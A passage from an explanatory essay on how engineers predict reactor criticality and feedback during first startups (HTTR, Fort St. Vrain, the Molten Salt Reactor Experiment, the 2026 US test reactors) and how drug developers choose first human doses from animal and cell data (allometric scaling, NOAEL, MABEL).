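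Point kinetics describes the effect by treating the whole core as a single point. Let *n* be the number of neutrons and *C* the number of fission products that have yet to release one. Write *β* for the delayed fraction, *l* for the lifetime of a prompt neutron and *λ* for the rate at which the fission products decay. In the simplest version, with one kind of fission product,

d*n*/d*t* = [(*ρ* − *β*)/*l*]*n* + *λC*

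d*C*/d*t* = (*β*/*l*)*n* − *λC*.

At a reactivity of 0.001, each generation of neutrons is about 0.1% larger than the last. If all neutrons were prompt, *β* and *C* would be zero and the number of neutrons would grow as e^(*t*/*T*), where the period *T* is *l*/*ρ*, or 0.1 seconds. The power would rise more than 20,000-fold in one second.

With *β* = 0.0065 and *λ* = 0.08 per second, the prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction, because *ρ* − *β* is negative. The core has to wait for the delayed ones. After a brief initial jump, growth is so slow that the two terms on the right of the first equation almost cancel, which gives *C* = (*β* − *ρ*)*n*/(*lλ*). Putting this into the second equation leaves

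*T* = (*β* − *ρ*)/(*λρ*) = 0.0055/0.00008 ≈ 69 seconds.

A period of 69 seconds leaves easily enough time to shut the reactor down. *Acceptance and Review Criteria for Reactor Tests*, a table of limits for an American pressurised-water reactor, allows 1.8 seconds for the control rods to drop into the core. In that time, the HTTR's power would grow by less than 3%.

This protection ends when *ρ* reaches *β*. At that point, called prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves and the period falls to a fraction of a second. Prompt criticality is only 0.0065 in reactivity above criticality, so crews must bring the core to criticality while staying well below prompt criticality.

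Engineers tested this account directly in the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the 1960s. Its liquid fuel circulated through the core and the pipes outside, so some fission products released their delayed neutrons where they could not contribute to the chain reaction. Engineers measured the effect by comparing the control rod's critical position with the fuel flowing and standing still. Bays reports that they had calculated a reactivity loss of 0.3% from the flow but measured 0.212%. The mechanism was right, but the first calculation had left out neutrons released in the spaces just above and below the core. A fuller calculation that included them gave 0.222%.

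### Sixteen columns predicted, nineteen needed

The HTTR's full core has 30 fuel columns. Each is a stack of hexagonal graphite blocks holding uranium in coated particles less than a millimetre across. Before the first loading, plain graphite blocks stood in place of the fuel columns. The crew replaced them with fuel, working from the outer ring inwards. After each loading step, they withdrew all the control rods and used the inverse count to predict criticality.

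Engineers had calculated in two ways how many fuel columns the core would need to go critical. One calculation used MVP, a Monte Carlo code that follows simulated neutrons one at a time through random collisions. The other used a chain of design codes that solve equations for the average behaviour of neutrons. Both predicted 16 columns, plus or minus one. The core went critical at 19, so the error was three times the stated uncertainty.

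The agreement between the two calculations was weaker evidence than it looked because both depended on what the engineers believed was in the graphite, even though they used different mathematics. Bays reports that the engineers later realised they had not accurately accounted for nitrogen in the fuel blocks or boron in the dummy blocks. Both elements absorb neutrons, boron so strongly that control rods often contain it, and a core with more absorption needs more fuel. After the engineers corrected the impurity levels in their calculations, updated the nuclear data and changed how the design codes treated the fuel particles, the prediction rose to 18 ± 1.

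The corrected range just reaches the true figure, but the engineers calculated it after they knew that figure. Bays's table of predicted and measured values lists the corrected 18 rather than the original 16, which makes the codes look more accurate than they were before startup. The remaining discrepancy may have other causes. One published explanation is that the design code ignored neutrons streaming out through the empty control rod holes in the surrounding graphite, and treated the neutron absorbers in the fuel blocks as spread evenly through the blocks instead of modelling each one.

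The error was conservative because the codes predicted criticality three columns too early. The crew was therefore alert sooner than necessary, and found at 16 columns that the core was still subcritical. Loading in steps would normally expose such an error well before then. In the invented example above, a core that was going to be critical at 16 columns should show an inverse count of about 0.57 at 12. If the crew had measured 0.7 instead, they would have known four columns before the predicted point that the calculation was off.

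If the graphite had been purer than the engineers thought and the core had needed only 13 columns, a single surplus column loaded with the rods out could have taken the core past prompt criticality. The excess reactivity of the HTTR's fuel, meaning the amount by which it would exceed criticality with the rods out, measured 12%. Spread evenly over the 11 columns that the crew added after the nineteenth, that gives a rough average of about 1.1% per column, which is more than the delayed neutron fraction of 0.65%.

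For this reason, crews at every reactor in Bays's survey except Fort St. Vrain loaded fuel with the control rods or drums inserted, and withdrew them only afterwards to measure. The HTTR's rods held the core's reactivity 43.7% below criticality, against a calculated 42.9%. An error of about 3% in the fuel calculation was small compared with that margin. The crew could then take the last step towards criticality by withdrawing the rods gradually, and reverse it by reinserting them.

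The error in the HTTR prediction was also unusually large. Engineers at the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment predicted that the core would go critical at 33.06 grams of uranium per litre of salt, and measured 32.85 ± 0.30. The prediction was off by 0.6%, less than the measurement uncertainty.

### Fort St. Vrain and the detectors that missed part of the core

Fort St. Vrain was a helium-cooled power reactor in Colorado, far larger than the HTTR, with 1,482 fuel elements in 247 columns. Its crew loaded them between December 1973 and January 1974. They kept the core subcritical throughout loading by placing steel cans filled with boron carbide in the control rod channels, and monitored the loading with temporary counters inside the core.

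The inverse counts jumped each time the crew moved a counter or added an absorber, but the curve's general shape was concave up, as calculated. The measured values stayed above the calculated ones, so the core was further from criticality than the engineers had expected. The team later fired short pulses of neutrons into the core, and these measurements initially gave the same result.

With the core full, the crew repeated the measurement while withdrawing control rods. By then they had removed the temporary counters and were relying on six detectors in the wall of the concrete vessel. This time the curve was concave down, so extending it would have overestimated how far the rods had to be withdrawn to reach criticality.

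The formula for *M* was correct, but these detectors mostly detected neutrons from the outer fuel. Because the inner and outer rods were inserted to different depths, the share of neutrons detected changed as the rods moved. When the reaction grows mainly in a region the detectors cover poorly, the count rate lags behind the reaction, and 1/*M* stays high until late in the withdrawal.

Bays describes the remedy as a limit on how fast operators could withdraw the rods. The slower withdrawal compensated for the poorer precursor signal but did not make the detectors more representative.

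A curve can therefore fall smoothly to zero and still mislead. The crew at Fort St. Vrain could recognise the problem because they knew from theory what shape to expect and could compare the curve with the loading curve from the same reactor. With neither the theory nor the loading curve, they would have had little reason to distrust it.

### Errors that appeared when the HTTR heated up

At first criticality a reactor produces almost no heat, so the crew learns little about how the core will behave at its operating temperature. Heating usually lowers *k*, partly because uranium-238 captures more neutrons as it gets hotter. Engineers express this effect as a temperature coefficient, the change in reactivity per degree. If the coefficient is negative, a rise in power heats the core, which lowers reactivity and slows the rise.

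The measured coefficients for the HTTR were between −0.01% and −0.02% per degree Celsius. The reactivity of 0.001 in the earlier example is 0.1%, so 5 to 10 degrees of warming would cancel it. The calculated coefficients agreed with the measurements when the coolant's average temperature was above 400 °C, but not below. In the worst case, the calculated coefficient was only −0.0025% per degree, which would require 40 degrees of warming to cancel the same reactivity.

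Operators of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment let this feedback control the reactor's power without moving the control rods. Over six hours they drew off more and more heat, and the power rose from about 4 to 354 kilowatts with only small oscillations. But the feedback was weaker than predicted, which is the less safe direction for an error. The calculated coefficient for the fuel and graphite together was 11% stronger than the measured one.

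The prediction of the HTTR's power coefficient had the largest relative error. This coefficient is the change in reactivity as power rises, including the effects of temperature and the build-up of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. The calculated and measured values agreed below 10 megawatts but not above, and the reactor's full power is 30 megawatts. Bays reports a maximum difference of 108%, where the code gave −0.24 and the crew measured −0.5.

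Underpredicting negative feedback is a conservative error if the concern is a power surge. But stronger feedback also means that the crew must add more reactivity to reach full power, and when the reactor cools, the reactivity lost to feedback returns and the control rods must absorb it. An engineer therefore has to name the failure in question before calling an error conservative. The code matched the measured coefficient over the first third of the power range and then went wrong, so early agreement was not enough reason to trust the code at higher power.

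In February 1997, before any fuel was in the core, the team also heated the reactor and found that shielding above the core exceeded its design temperature limit because too little cold helium was flowing past the tubes that house the control rods. The engineers redesigned the cooling and tested it again.

The HTTR team handled a later problem differently. During tests at 20 megawatts, the reactor's core support plate ran hotter than predicted, and the trend indicated that it would exceed its 470 °C limit at 30 megawatts. They looked for the cause, re-examined the limit and raised it to 530 °C. The reactor reached full power on 7 December 2001, with coolant leaving the core at 850 °C.

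The forecast succeeded because measurements at two-thirds power gave warning of a problem at full power while the crew could still stop. Raising the limit is harder to judge. In the inequality *x* + *s* + *e* < *f*, the engineers kept the next step the same and raised *f*. That is legitimate if the original limit was stricter than the material required, as design limits often are, and if the new analysis would have reached the same result with no reactor waiting to go to full power. The temperatures alone cannot show whether either condition was met.

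### Which mismatches stop a startup

No prediction is perfect, so a crew at a hold point needs to know beforehand how large a mismatch it can accept. *Acceptance and Review Criteria for Reactor Tests* sets two levels of criteria. Broadly, missing a review criterion means engineers should look into the calculation, while missing an acceptance criterion puts the plant's safety in doubt.

The cooling water in a pressurised-water reactor contains dissolved boron, and the crew can bring the reactor to criticality by diluting the boron. With all the control rods out, the boron concentration at criticality must be within 100 parts per million of the prediction to be acceptable and within 50 to pass review.

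To pass review, the control rods' combined strength should be no more than 10% above or below the prediction. The acceptance criterion fails only if the rods are too weak, because overly strong rods do not endanger the plant, although they do suggest that the model is wrong. Similarly, the temperature coefficient must be close to the predicted value to pass review, but acceptance requires only that it be negative in the operating range. By these standards, the HTTR's temperature coefficient would probably have led the engineers to recheck their calculations without stopping the reactor.

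Control rods can turn out significantly weaker than designed, as they did at Superphénix, a very large French reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The engineers then adjusted the nuclear data in their model until the calculated values fitted the measured ones. Such an adjustment makes a model more useful for running that reactor, but the resulting fit isn't evidence that the model would correctly predict the behavior of another reactor.

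When a result misses an acceptance criterion, testing pauses. Under the Idaho National Laboratory procedure that Bays describes, staff look for the source of the error in the design calculation, the arrangement of the core, the fuel and the instruments. If they cannot resolve it, they notify the Department of Energy and take corrective action before continuing. By contrast, the published reports on the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment contain predictions and results but no acceptance criteria.

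A 2024 American standard for the first startup of advanced reactors specifies what a crew must measure. Bays notes that measuring a quantity is compulsory if it enters the safety analysis and an error in it could reduce the safety margin. Measuring quantities that serve only to check computer codes is optional. Under an older standard for critical experiments, people working with an unfamiliar arrangement may add reactivity by hand only up to a predicted *k* of 0.90. Beyond that they must work by remote control. This leaves 0.10 for errors in the prediction, several times the HTTR's error, but like the 15% flutter margin, it is the same however accurate the model is.

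### Building a core to test the codes

Engineers can also find out how wrong their codes are before they build the reactor. They can use a critical assembly, a simplified core that runs at almost no power, so it needs no cooling system and is easy to rearrange. A crew can bring it to criticality repeatedly without breaking anything, which gives engineers a kind of evidence that flight testers rarely have.

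The HTTR had such an assembly, the VHTRC. It was a six-sided block of graphite 2.4 metres across and 2.4 metres long, split into a fixed half and a movable half. Forty electric heaters warmed it evenly, so physicists could measure the temperature coefficient without nuclear heat. They built it largely because nobody had reported measurements of how temperature affects a core of this type fully loaded with low-enriched uranium.

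The HTTR's codes still missed by three columns. A critical assembly can be used to test the physics in a code, but not to measure what is in the graphite that goes into a different reactor. So a code's error on the assembly is a good estimate of its error on the reactor only where the two are alike. When they are closely alike, the prediction can be very accurate. Engineers used a mock-up of the core of the Southwest Experimental Fast Oxide Reactor, an American test reactor of the 1960s, to predict that the reactor would reach criticality with 519 fuel rods. It needed the equivalent of 518.

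Bays says that critical assemblies also help set the acceptance bands for startup tests, because they show how large a mismatch is normal. The United States has lost some of its capacity for such work, including a large split-table machine in Idaho. In 2028, Idaho National Laboratory plans to commission a replacement called SPARC, which could hold a core about 2 metres on each side.

### The American test reactors of 2026

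Five new reactors went critical in the United States between June and August 2026, more first startups of new designs than the country had seen in decades. All were part of a Department of Energy programme created after a presidential order set a goal of at least three reactors reaching criticality by 4 July. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 came first, at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed in Utah on 18 June (Department of Energy, 2026). Deployable Energy's Unity went critical on 1 July and Aalo Atomics' test reactor on 4 July (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026). Oklo's Groves, in Texas, went critical on 5 August.

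Five new cores should be a good test of today's codes, because somebody must have calculated a critical state for each one before the crew found the real one. Antares described its startup in Nuclear Engineering International's *Antares reactor meets DOE milestone* as a test that "closes the loop between design prediction and physical realisation".

But the Department of Energy (2026) gives neither a predicted nor a measured critical state for the Mark-0, its *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) gives neither for Groves, and World Nuclear News gives neither for any of the five. The developers don't seem to have published a comparison yet. Without one, outsiders know that each core went critical, as the HTTR did, but not whether it did so in the state its designers predicted.

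Valar's case would be especially informative because the company ran a separate critical experiment, NOVA, before starting Ward 250. NOVA's core was modelled on the reactor's, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics project achieves early criticality milestone*. If Valar used NOVA to correct its codes and then wrote down a prediction for Ward 250, the two results would show how well a correction carries over from an assembly to the reactor it imitates.

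The Department of Energy's further statement that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely" claims too much. Power Magazine reports that the Mark-0 produces no measurable heat and has no system for removing heat or converting it to power. Its startup could check the critical state and the strength of the controls, but not feedback at power or the temperature of structures around a hot core, where the HTTR's engineers had several of their surprises. Heating the core from outside can fill part of this gap. In July, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *ZiaCore microreactor successfully achieves criticality* (2026) announced a zero-power experiment at high temperature, similar to those the VHTRC's heaters had allowed. Testing how a core behaves when it heats itself still requires a reactor that makes power, which Antares expects to have running at the same facility in about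 a year.

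## First human doses: predicting exposure to a new drug

Drug developers must choose a first dose, a highest dose and the steps between them before anyone has taken the drug. They work from tests on rats, dogs, monkeys and human cells in dishes. They have no stand-in for a person as close as the mock-up cores that reactor engineers can build from much the same materials as a real core.

Developers first use pharmacokinetics, which describes what the body does to a drug, to predict how much exposure a dose will produce. They then use pharmacodynamics, which describes what the drug does to the body, to predict the effect or harm that will follow from that exposure. Exposure is expressed as either the drug's peak concentration in the blood (Cmax) or the area under the curve of concentration against time (AUC). It is a better distance variable than the dose because two people who swallow the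 same tablet may absorb different amounts.

### From dose to concentration

Clearance (*CL*) is the volume of blood plasma from which the body removes all the drug in an hour. At a concentration *C*, the body therefore removes *CL* × *C* of the drug each hour, and *CL* × AUC in total. That total has to equal the amount that reached the bloodstream, which is the dose *D* multiplied by the bioavailability *F*, the fraction of a swallowed dose that gets through the gut and liver unchanged. So

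AUC = *F* × *D* / *CL*.

The peak depends more on the volume of distribution (*V*), the volume the drug would occupy if its concentration were the same everywhere as in plasma. *V* can be larger than the whole body, because a drug that collects in fat or muscle leaves little in the plasma. If the body behaved like a single well-stirred tank, the concentration would halve every 0.693 × *V*/*CL* hours. This half-life determines how long an excessive dose stays in the body. After a day, about 2.5% of a drug with a half-life of 4.5 hours remains, compared with 97% of an antibody with a half-life of three weeks.

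### Scaling up from animals

*What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?*, a 2025 paper for medicinal chemists, describes three broad ways to estimate these quantities for humans: scaling up from animals by body weight, extrapolating from measurements in cells and tissue, or building a physiologically based model.

The first of these is called allometric scaling. Small animals clear drugs faster for their weight than large ones, and clearance rises with roughly the 0.75 power of body weight *W*:

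*CL*(human) = *CL*(animal) × [*W*(human)/*W*(animal)]^0.75.

Suppose a 250-gram rat clears a drug at 0.5 litres an hour. A 60-kilogram adult weighs 240 times as much, and raising 240 to the power 0.75 gives about 61, so the predicted human clearance is about 30 litres an hour. Scaling in direct proportion to weight would give 120 litres an hour and a quarter of the predicted exposure. Volume of distribution rises roughly in proportion to weight, so the predicted human half-life is about four times as long as the rat's.

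The exponent of 0.75 is an observed pattern, and individual drugs depart from it. Developers can instead estimate the exponent from the species they have tested, but they rarely have more than a few, so the estimate is imprecise. In a worked example in *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of the method, the predicted human clearance is 110 millilitres a minute, with a 95% prediction interval from about 6 to 1,970.

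Physiologically based models replace the single tank with a compartment for each organ, joined by the flow of blood. For an organ that does not break down the drug,

*V* d*C*/d*t* = *Q*(*C*ᵢₙ − *C*/*K*),

where *V* is now the organ's volume, *Q* the blood flow through it, *C*ᵢₙ the concentration in the arriving blood and *K* the ratio of the concentration in the tissue to that in the blood leaving it. For the liver, modellers subtract a term for metabolism, which they can measure in human liver cells. Because physiologists already know the sizes and blood flows of human organs, modellers can go from monkey to human by changing the anatomy instead of extending a line.

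The model still has to include every route by which the drug leaves the body. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling of Biologic Case Studies in Monkeys and Humans* tested such models on antibodies and similar drugs. In monkeys, the predicted AUC was 1.9% too low on average. In humans, it was 254% too high on average, with individual errors between 53% and 617%, until the modellers adjusted an additional clearance term. Even before that adjustment, the predicted peaks in humans were only 15% too high. The body has removed little of the drug soon after an infusion, so a model with the wrong clearance can still get the peak right.

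Underestimating exposure is the dangerous error when a team is choosing a starting dose, because an overestimate leads them to give less of the drug.

### The no-adverse-effect dose and the factor of ten

The older rule for setting a first dose requires almost no prediction of exposure. Under the FDA's 2005 guidance for healthy volunteers, developers scale the dose itself, starting from the highest dose that did animals no significant harm, known as the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). They convert it for body surface area using factors of 6 for a rat and 37 for a human.

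A trial of anle138b, a candidate drug for Parkinson's disease, followed this rule. *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b* reports a NOAEL in rats of 50 milligrams per kilogram a day. Multiplying by 6/37 gives a human equivalent of 8.1 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing by ten gives 0.81. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 49 milligrams, which the team rounded to 50.

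Scaling by surface area amounts to using an exponent of 0.67 instead of 0.75. The FDA acknowledged that 0.75 fits the highest tolerable doses of cancer drugs better, and it would have raised the 49 milligrams to about 74. The agency kept 0.67 because researchers already used it widely, nobody had shown that another method was better for NOAELs, and it gives lower starting doses. The rule therefore deliberately errs toward low doses, even before the division by ten.

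The FDA lists what the customary factor of ten has to cover: people may be more sensitive than animals, may absorb or break down the drug differently, and may suffer harms that are hard to detect in a rat, such as headaches, muscle pain or mental disturbance. The agency does not explain why the factor should be ten, but developers mostly use it. *Translatability of preclinical to early clinical tolerable and pharmacologically active dose ranges* examined trials of drugs that act on the brain and found that 22 of them, or 88%, used starting doses at least ten times lower than the human equivalent of the NOAEL. Two of the exceptions were trials of cannabinoid drugs, with starting doses 1.8 and 5.3 times lower than that level. The investigators judged this safe because the animals' blood pressure changes were temporary, easy to monitor and specific to the species, and because similar drugs had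 a known safety record.

Scaled doses can also mislead about how much exposure a species tolerates, as the anle138b figures show. Monkeys tolerated 125 milligrams per kilogram, a human equivalent of about 40, which was five times the equivalent for rats. But the male monkeys' AUC at that dose was 15,700 nanogram-hours per millilitre, against 25,600 in male rats at their own NOAEL. Because the monkeys had less of the drug in their blood over time despite the larger dose, their high NOAEL is poor evidence that primates can withstand more exposure.

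In its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the EMA treats expected exposure as more relevant than relative dose, and asks for up-to-date modelling or allometric factors to estimate it. In 2005, the FDA had considered such models impractical for most new drugs. A model of the drug's concentration in plasma would miss any harm from an unidentified breakdown product or from drug accumulating outside the blood.

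### Starting from the smallest effect

Some drugs cause harm when their intended effect is too strong. For example, a drug that activates the immune system against a tumour can activate it too strongly. For these drugs, developers estimate the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose they expect to have a measurable effect in a person, and start at or near it.

One way to find it is through receptor occupancy, the fraction of a drug's target molecules that have drug attached. At equilibrium, drug molecules attach as fast as they come loose. If *K*d is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, then

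occupancy = *C*/(*C* + *K*d).

Occupancy is 10% when the drug's concentration is one-ninth of *K*d and 90% when it is nine times *K*d, an 81-fold increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *K*d is 90 nanograms per millilitre and that an injected antibody initially stays in 3 litres of plasma. Reaching 10% occupancy then requires a concentration of 10 nanograms per millilitre, or a dose of 30 micrograms.

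*First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* explains that developers typically keep the first dose of an antibody that activates its target far below 10% receptor occupancy. Regulators turned to the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) after a 2006 London trial in which a first dose of the antibody TGN1412 left six healthy volunteers critically ill. That dose was later estimated to have occupied about 90% of the antibody's receptors. The glioma team's starting dose corresponded to 0.17% occupancy and was 1,040 times lower than one-tenth of the effective dose predicted from the team's animal data.

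But occupancy measures binding, and a small amount of binding can sometimes have a large effect. ERY974 is a T-cell engager, an antibody that binds an immune cell with one arm and a tumour cell with the other so that the immune cell kills the tumour cell. A few such links may be enough to produce an effect. According to *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*, reaching 10% occupancy took between 300 and 40,000 times the concentration that already had an effect on cells. A starting dose based on the 10% ceiling would therefore have been far too high.

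The developers instead started from how well the drug killed tumour cells in a dish. They took the concentration that produced 10% of the maximum effect and calculated that a patient would reach it, at peak, with a dose of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram. Dividing the NOAEL in animals by ten gave 3.2. They chose 3, which is less than a fifth of a microgram for a 60-kilogram adult. The two methods gave similar doses for this drug, but their results for the glioma antibody differed a thousandfold.

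### GRT6018: a prediction checked against a trial

*Allometric and Population pharmacokinetic Modeling for Human Dose Prediction* compares the predictions for a first-in-human trial of GRT6018 with the trial's results. Khalil, Lindauer and Pasikanti presented it at the 2025 PAGE meeting, a conference on mathematical modelling of drugs. GRT6018, from the German company Grünenthal, activates the nociceptin receptor.

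The team fitted one model to 11 studies in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. They fixed the exponents at 0.75 for clearance and 1 for volume; estimating them from the data instead made no significant difference. For a 60-kilogram person, they predicted a clearance of 28.2 litres an hour and a volume of distribution of 184 litres. These values give a half-life of 0.693 × 184/28.2, or about 4.5 hours, the same as in their fuller model. They assumed a bioavailability of 35%.

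The researchers chose a starting dose of 1 milligram based on the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) and a dose range of 1 to 150 milligrams based on expected receptor binding. Across the single-dose groups, predictions of the average peak concentration were off by 16% to 59%, with a mean error of 40%. Predictions of AUC, a measure of total exposure to the drug, were off by 3% to 37%, with a mean error of 25%.

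The first dose-escalation meeting was a hold point, where the team could compare the model with concentrations measured in the volunteers. Raising the assumed bioavailability from 35% to 45% cut the mean error to 25% for peak concentration and 15% for AUC. Some of this improvement comes from fitting, because the team tested the corrected model partly on the same volunteers whose blood samples had shown the higher bioavailability.

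The correction also shows that the original predictions were too low on balance, which is the unsafe direction. By the AUC formula, it raised every predicted exposure by 29%, and this brought the predictions closer to the measurements. Percentages make such errors look smaller than they are. If the largest error, 59%, was an underestimate, the true peak was about 2.4 times the predicted one.

No one had to change the planned doses, because the trial did not depend on predictions that precise. It started from a dose expected to do almost nothing, and the doses covered a 150-fold range. Khalil and colleagues also note that GRT6018 was a favourable case because it dissolves and passes through the gut wall easily. They suggest that drugs with more complicated absorption may require physiologically based models.

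### How often predictions of exposure are right

One successful trial is little evidence about the next drug. Companies can better estimate their prediction error from many trials, because every first-in-human trial tests a prediction by measuring concentrations in the blood. *Improving the Accuracy of Predicted Human Pharmacokinetics* (Davies, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reviewed two decades of these tests at AstraZeneca, covering 116 candidate drugs. A prediction is usually considered accurate if it is within twofold of the true value, meaning between half and double. AstraZeneca's predictions met this standard for 78% of peak concentrations, 70% of half-lives and 64% of AUCs.

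Surveys of clearance predictions report lower accuracy. *Multi-task gradient boosting with multi-modal molecular representations*, a paper on machine learning for the same task, cites a comparison by a consortium of drug companies in which traditional methods came within twofold of the observed value for 50–60% of compounds. It also cites a machine-learning model that was more accurate than mechanistic models but still off by a factor of 2.5 on average across 645 drugs. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, reports that predictions from rats fell within twofold for 52–65% of drugs. Studies disagreed about whether adding data from dogs improves predictions. One study in the review found that bioavailability, the number that GRT6018's developers had to correct, correlates poorly between species.

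These records are good enough to estimate *e*, the error term in the inequality for a safe step. AstraZeneca's AUC predictions were within twofold 64% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are as often high as low, about 95% of predictions would be within a factor of 4.4. About one in 400 would be off by more than tenfold, half of those in the unsafe direction. Extreme errors are probably more common than a bell curve implies, but a tenfold margin should still cover most errors in predicted exposure if it had nothing else to cover.

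### Exposure is easier to predict than harm

The second link, from exposure to effect, has no comparable record. *Prediction of active human dose* (Peters, Petersson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed predictions of the effective dose for 15 drugs from Merck KGaA. It found that the company had underestimated the dose for five of them because the drugs reached the expected concentrations but had less effect than expected. Overestimating a drug's potency makes a starting dose safer, but a team could as easily underestimate it.

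A preliminary FDA analysis, Saber's *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection* (2023), tested a simple model on drugs already in use. The model calculates a first dose from a clearance scaled from animals and a target concentration. One of the drugs was the cancer antibody pembrolizumab, which doctors give at 200 milligrams every three weeks. With a target concentration taken from laboratory tests on cells, the model gave a first dose of 0.263 milligrams. With the concentration that a related antibody maintains in patients, it gave 163 milligrams, about 600 times as much. Changing the scaling exponent from 0.75 to 0.85 and the assumed body weight from 60 to 70 kilograms raised the second figure only to 245 milligrams, so the main uncertainty was which concentration to aim for.

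An error in exposure also matters more for some drugs than for others. Pharmacologists often describe the effect of a drug, as a fraction of its maximum, by

effect = *C*ⁿ/(*C*ⁿ + EC₅₀ⁿ),

where EC₅₀ is the concentration that gives half the maximum and *n* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a team aims for 10% of the maximum effect and the true concentration turns out to be double the prediction. If *n* is 1, the effect is 18%. If *n* is 4, it is 64%. The same twofold error, which most surveys would count as just acceptable, is harmless in one case and possibly disastrous in the other. This is why both regulators ask for more caution when the dose–response curve is steep.

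The steepness in humans is hard to learn from animals, and sometimes animals provide no information. ISB 2001 is a cancer drug that binds three targets, and the part that binds human T cells does not bind the equivalent molecule in macaques. Its developers therefore had no conventional animal data on exposure, efficacy or toxicity, according to *Clinical validation of a QSP model for ISB 2001*. The EMA notes that the risk of a drug so specific to humans is harder to judge, though not necessarily higher.

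An animal that has a drug's target can still respond to the drug differently from a human. *TGN1412* describes how the antibody's developers chose macaques because their T cells carry the receptor it binds, and found no adverse effects at 50 milligrams per kilogram a week. The receptor was similar in macaques and humans, but the drug had different effects after binding to it, which a binding test could not have revealed.

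Trials also rarely find the exposure at which a drug becomes harmful, whereas NASA flew its test wing until it broke. The EMA considers it inappropriate to raise doses in healthy volunteers until they can no longer tolerate them, and generally wants their exposure kept within the range where the drug has its intended effect. A well-run trial therefore produces many measured concentrations and, ideally, no serious harm. Each drug's results help improve predictions of concentration but do little to correct predictions of harm. The failure to be predicted is also less well defined than flutter. The FDA's method counts almost any significant adverse effect in an animal, and a new drug may cause one in people that no one thought to look for.

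Trial teams compensate with procedural safeguards. Under the EMA guideline, they must state in advance the largest permitted dose increase from one group of volunteers to the next, and a maximum exposure. The HTTR's engineers could re-examine a temperature limit and raise it during startup, but a trial team needs approval for a substantial amendment before exceeding its maximum exposure. The agency also recommends measuring a biological effect of the drug where possible, which may serve as a precursor signal. It suggests that a slow infusion can be better than a quick injection because staff can stop it, an option they do not have once a volunteer has swallowed a tablet.

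### Are MABEL doses too low?

If the first dose is very low, a patient with advanced cancer who joins the first group may receive too little of the drug to help, and each additional step delays a dose that might. *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL* (Matsumoto, 2026), a commentary by a committee of industry, academic and regulatory scientists, argues that highly conservative starting doses have led to long escalations with exposures too low to treat anyone. The committee proposes a decision tree that accounts for each drug's risk, instead of using MABEL for every drug that acts on the immune system.

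Saber's data partly support this complaint. For 14 ordinary antibodies that activate the immune system, the simple model gave starting doses between 150 and 36,000 times lower than doses people had already received. If each step triples the dose, a team would need about 5 steps to cover the smaller gap and 10 to cover the larger. *A Novel Approach for Quantifying the Pharmacological Activity of T-Cell Engagers* reanalysed cibisatamab, which had started at 50 micrograms, and concluded from its later clinical record that a start nine times higher would have been acceptable. That would have saved two tripling steps, but the original team did not have those results when it chose the dose.

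For T-cell engagers, the same analysis supports the cautious side. Even with well-chosen laboratory tests, the starting doses were only 4 to 600 times lower than doses that people had received. Across all the inputs Saber tried, 43% of the estimates for these drugs were unsafe, mostly because the target concentration came from a laboratory test that was irrelevant or not sensitive enough. For one product, even a good test gave a safe dose only with an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.85.

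Saber defined "unsafe" strictly, as any starting dose more than a third of a dose that patients had tolerated reasonably well, so some of these starting doses might have harmed nobody. But a developer has to choose the test and the exponent before the trial, without knowing which estimates will later count as safe. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a review from September 2026, still recommends MABEL as the main method for potent immune stimulants. It says the result may be too conservative, but that steep responses can cause harm at exposures where standard animal studies predict none.

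The evidence therefore favours higher starting doses for ordinary antibodies similar to ones doctors already use, but much less so for T-cell engagers. The EMA already allows for this distinction. It relates the starting dose to the MABEL, the pharmacologically active dose or the NOAEL, depending on how uncertain the developer is, and accepts that a dose far below the expected active dose may be inappropriate for some patients.

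### Moving away from animal tests

American regulators are relying less on animals to make this prediction. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out routine animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs in favour of computer models and human cells, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. In May 2026, it proposed cutting animal studies for certain cancer drugs. The FDA's *Streamlined approach could reduce time and cost to bring new cancer drugs* (2026) includes options to test one relevant species instead of two and to replace some animal studies altogether.

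The FDA's June draft guidance on the first dose, *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection for Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level* (2026), covers the use of mechanistic models to find the MABEL. *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that such models represent how a drug engages its target and what biological responses follow, so they are an attempt to calculate the second link as well as the first. According to AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026), the agency thinks they may be particularly useful for drugs that activate T cells or release cytokines, the signalling proteins of the immune system. ISB 2001's developers had already used such a model, built partly on clinical data from a similar drug, to start near the dose they expected to work.

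The FDA describes the draft as part of "moving away from historical methods of using animal toxicology studies", but the agency has not abandoned those methods. The draft is not binding, and in August 2026 the FDA still listed its 2005 guidance, which uses the NOAEL and the factor of ten, as final.

Tests on human cells can plausibly replace some of the current methods for predicting exposure. *DigiLoCS* used measurements from small devices containing living liver cells to predict human clearance for 32 drugs. Conventional scaling of such measurements gave clearances 0.56 times the true values, which would make predicted exposure nearly double the true exposure. The new model gave clearances 1.04 times the true values. Researchers could check both methods because people had already received the drugs.

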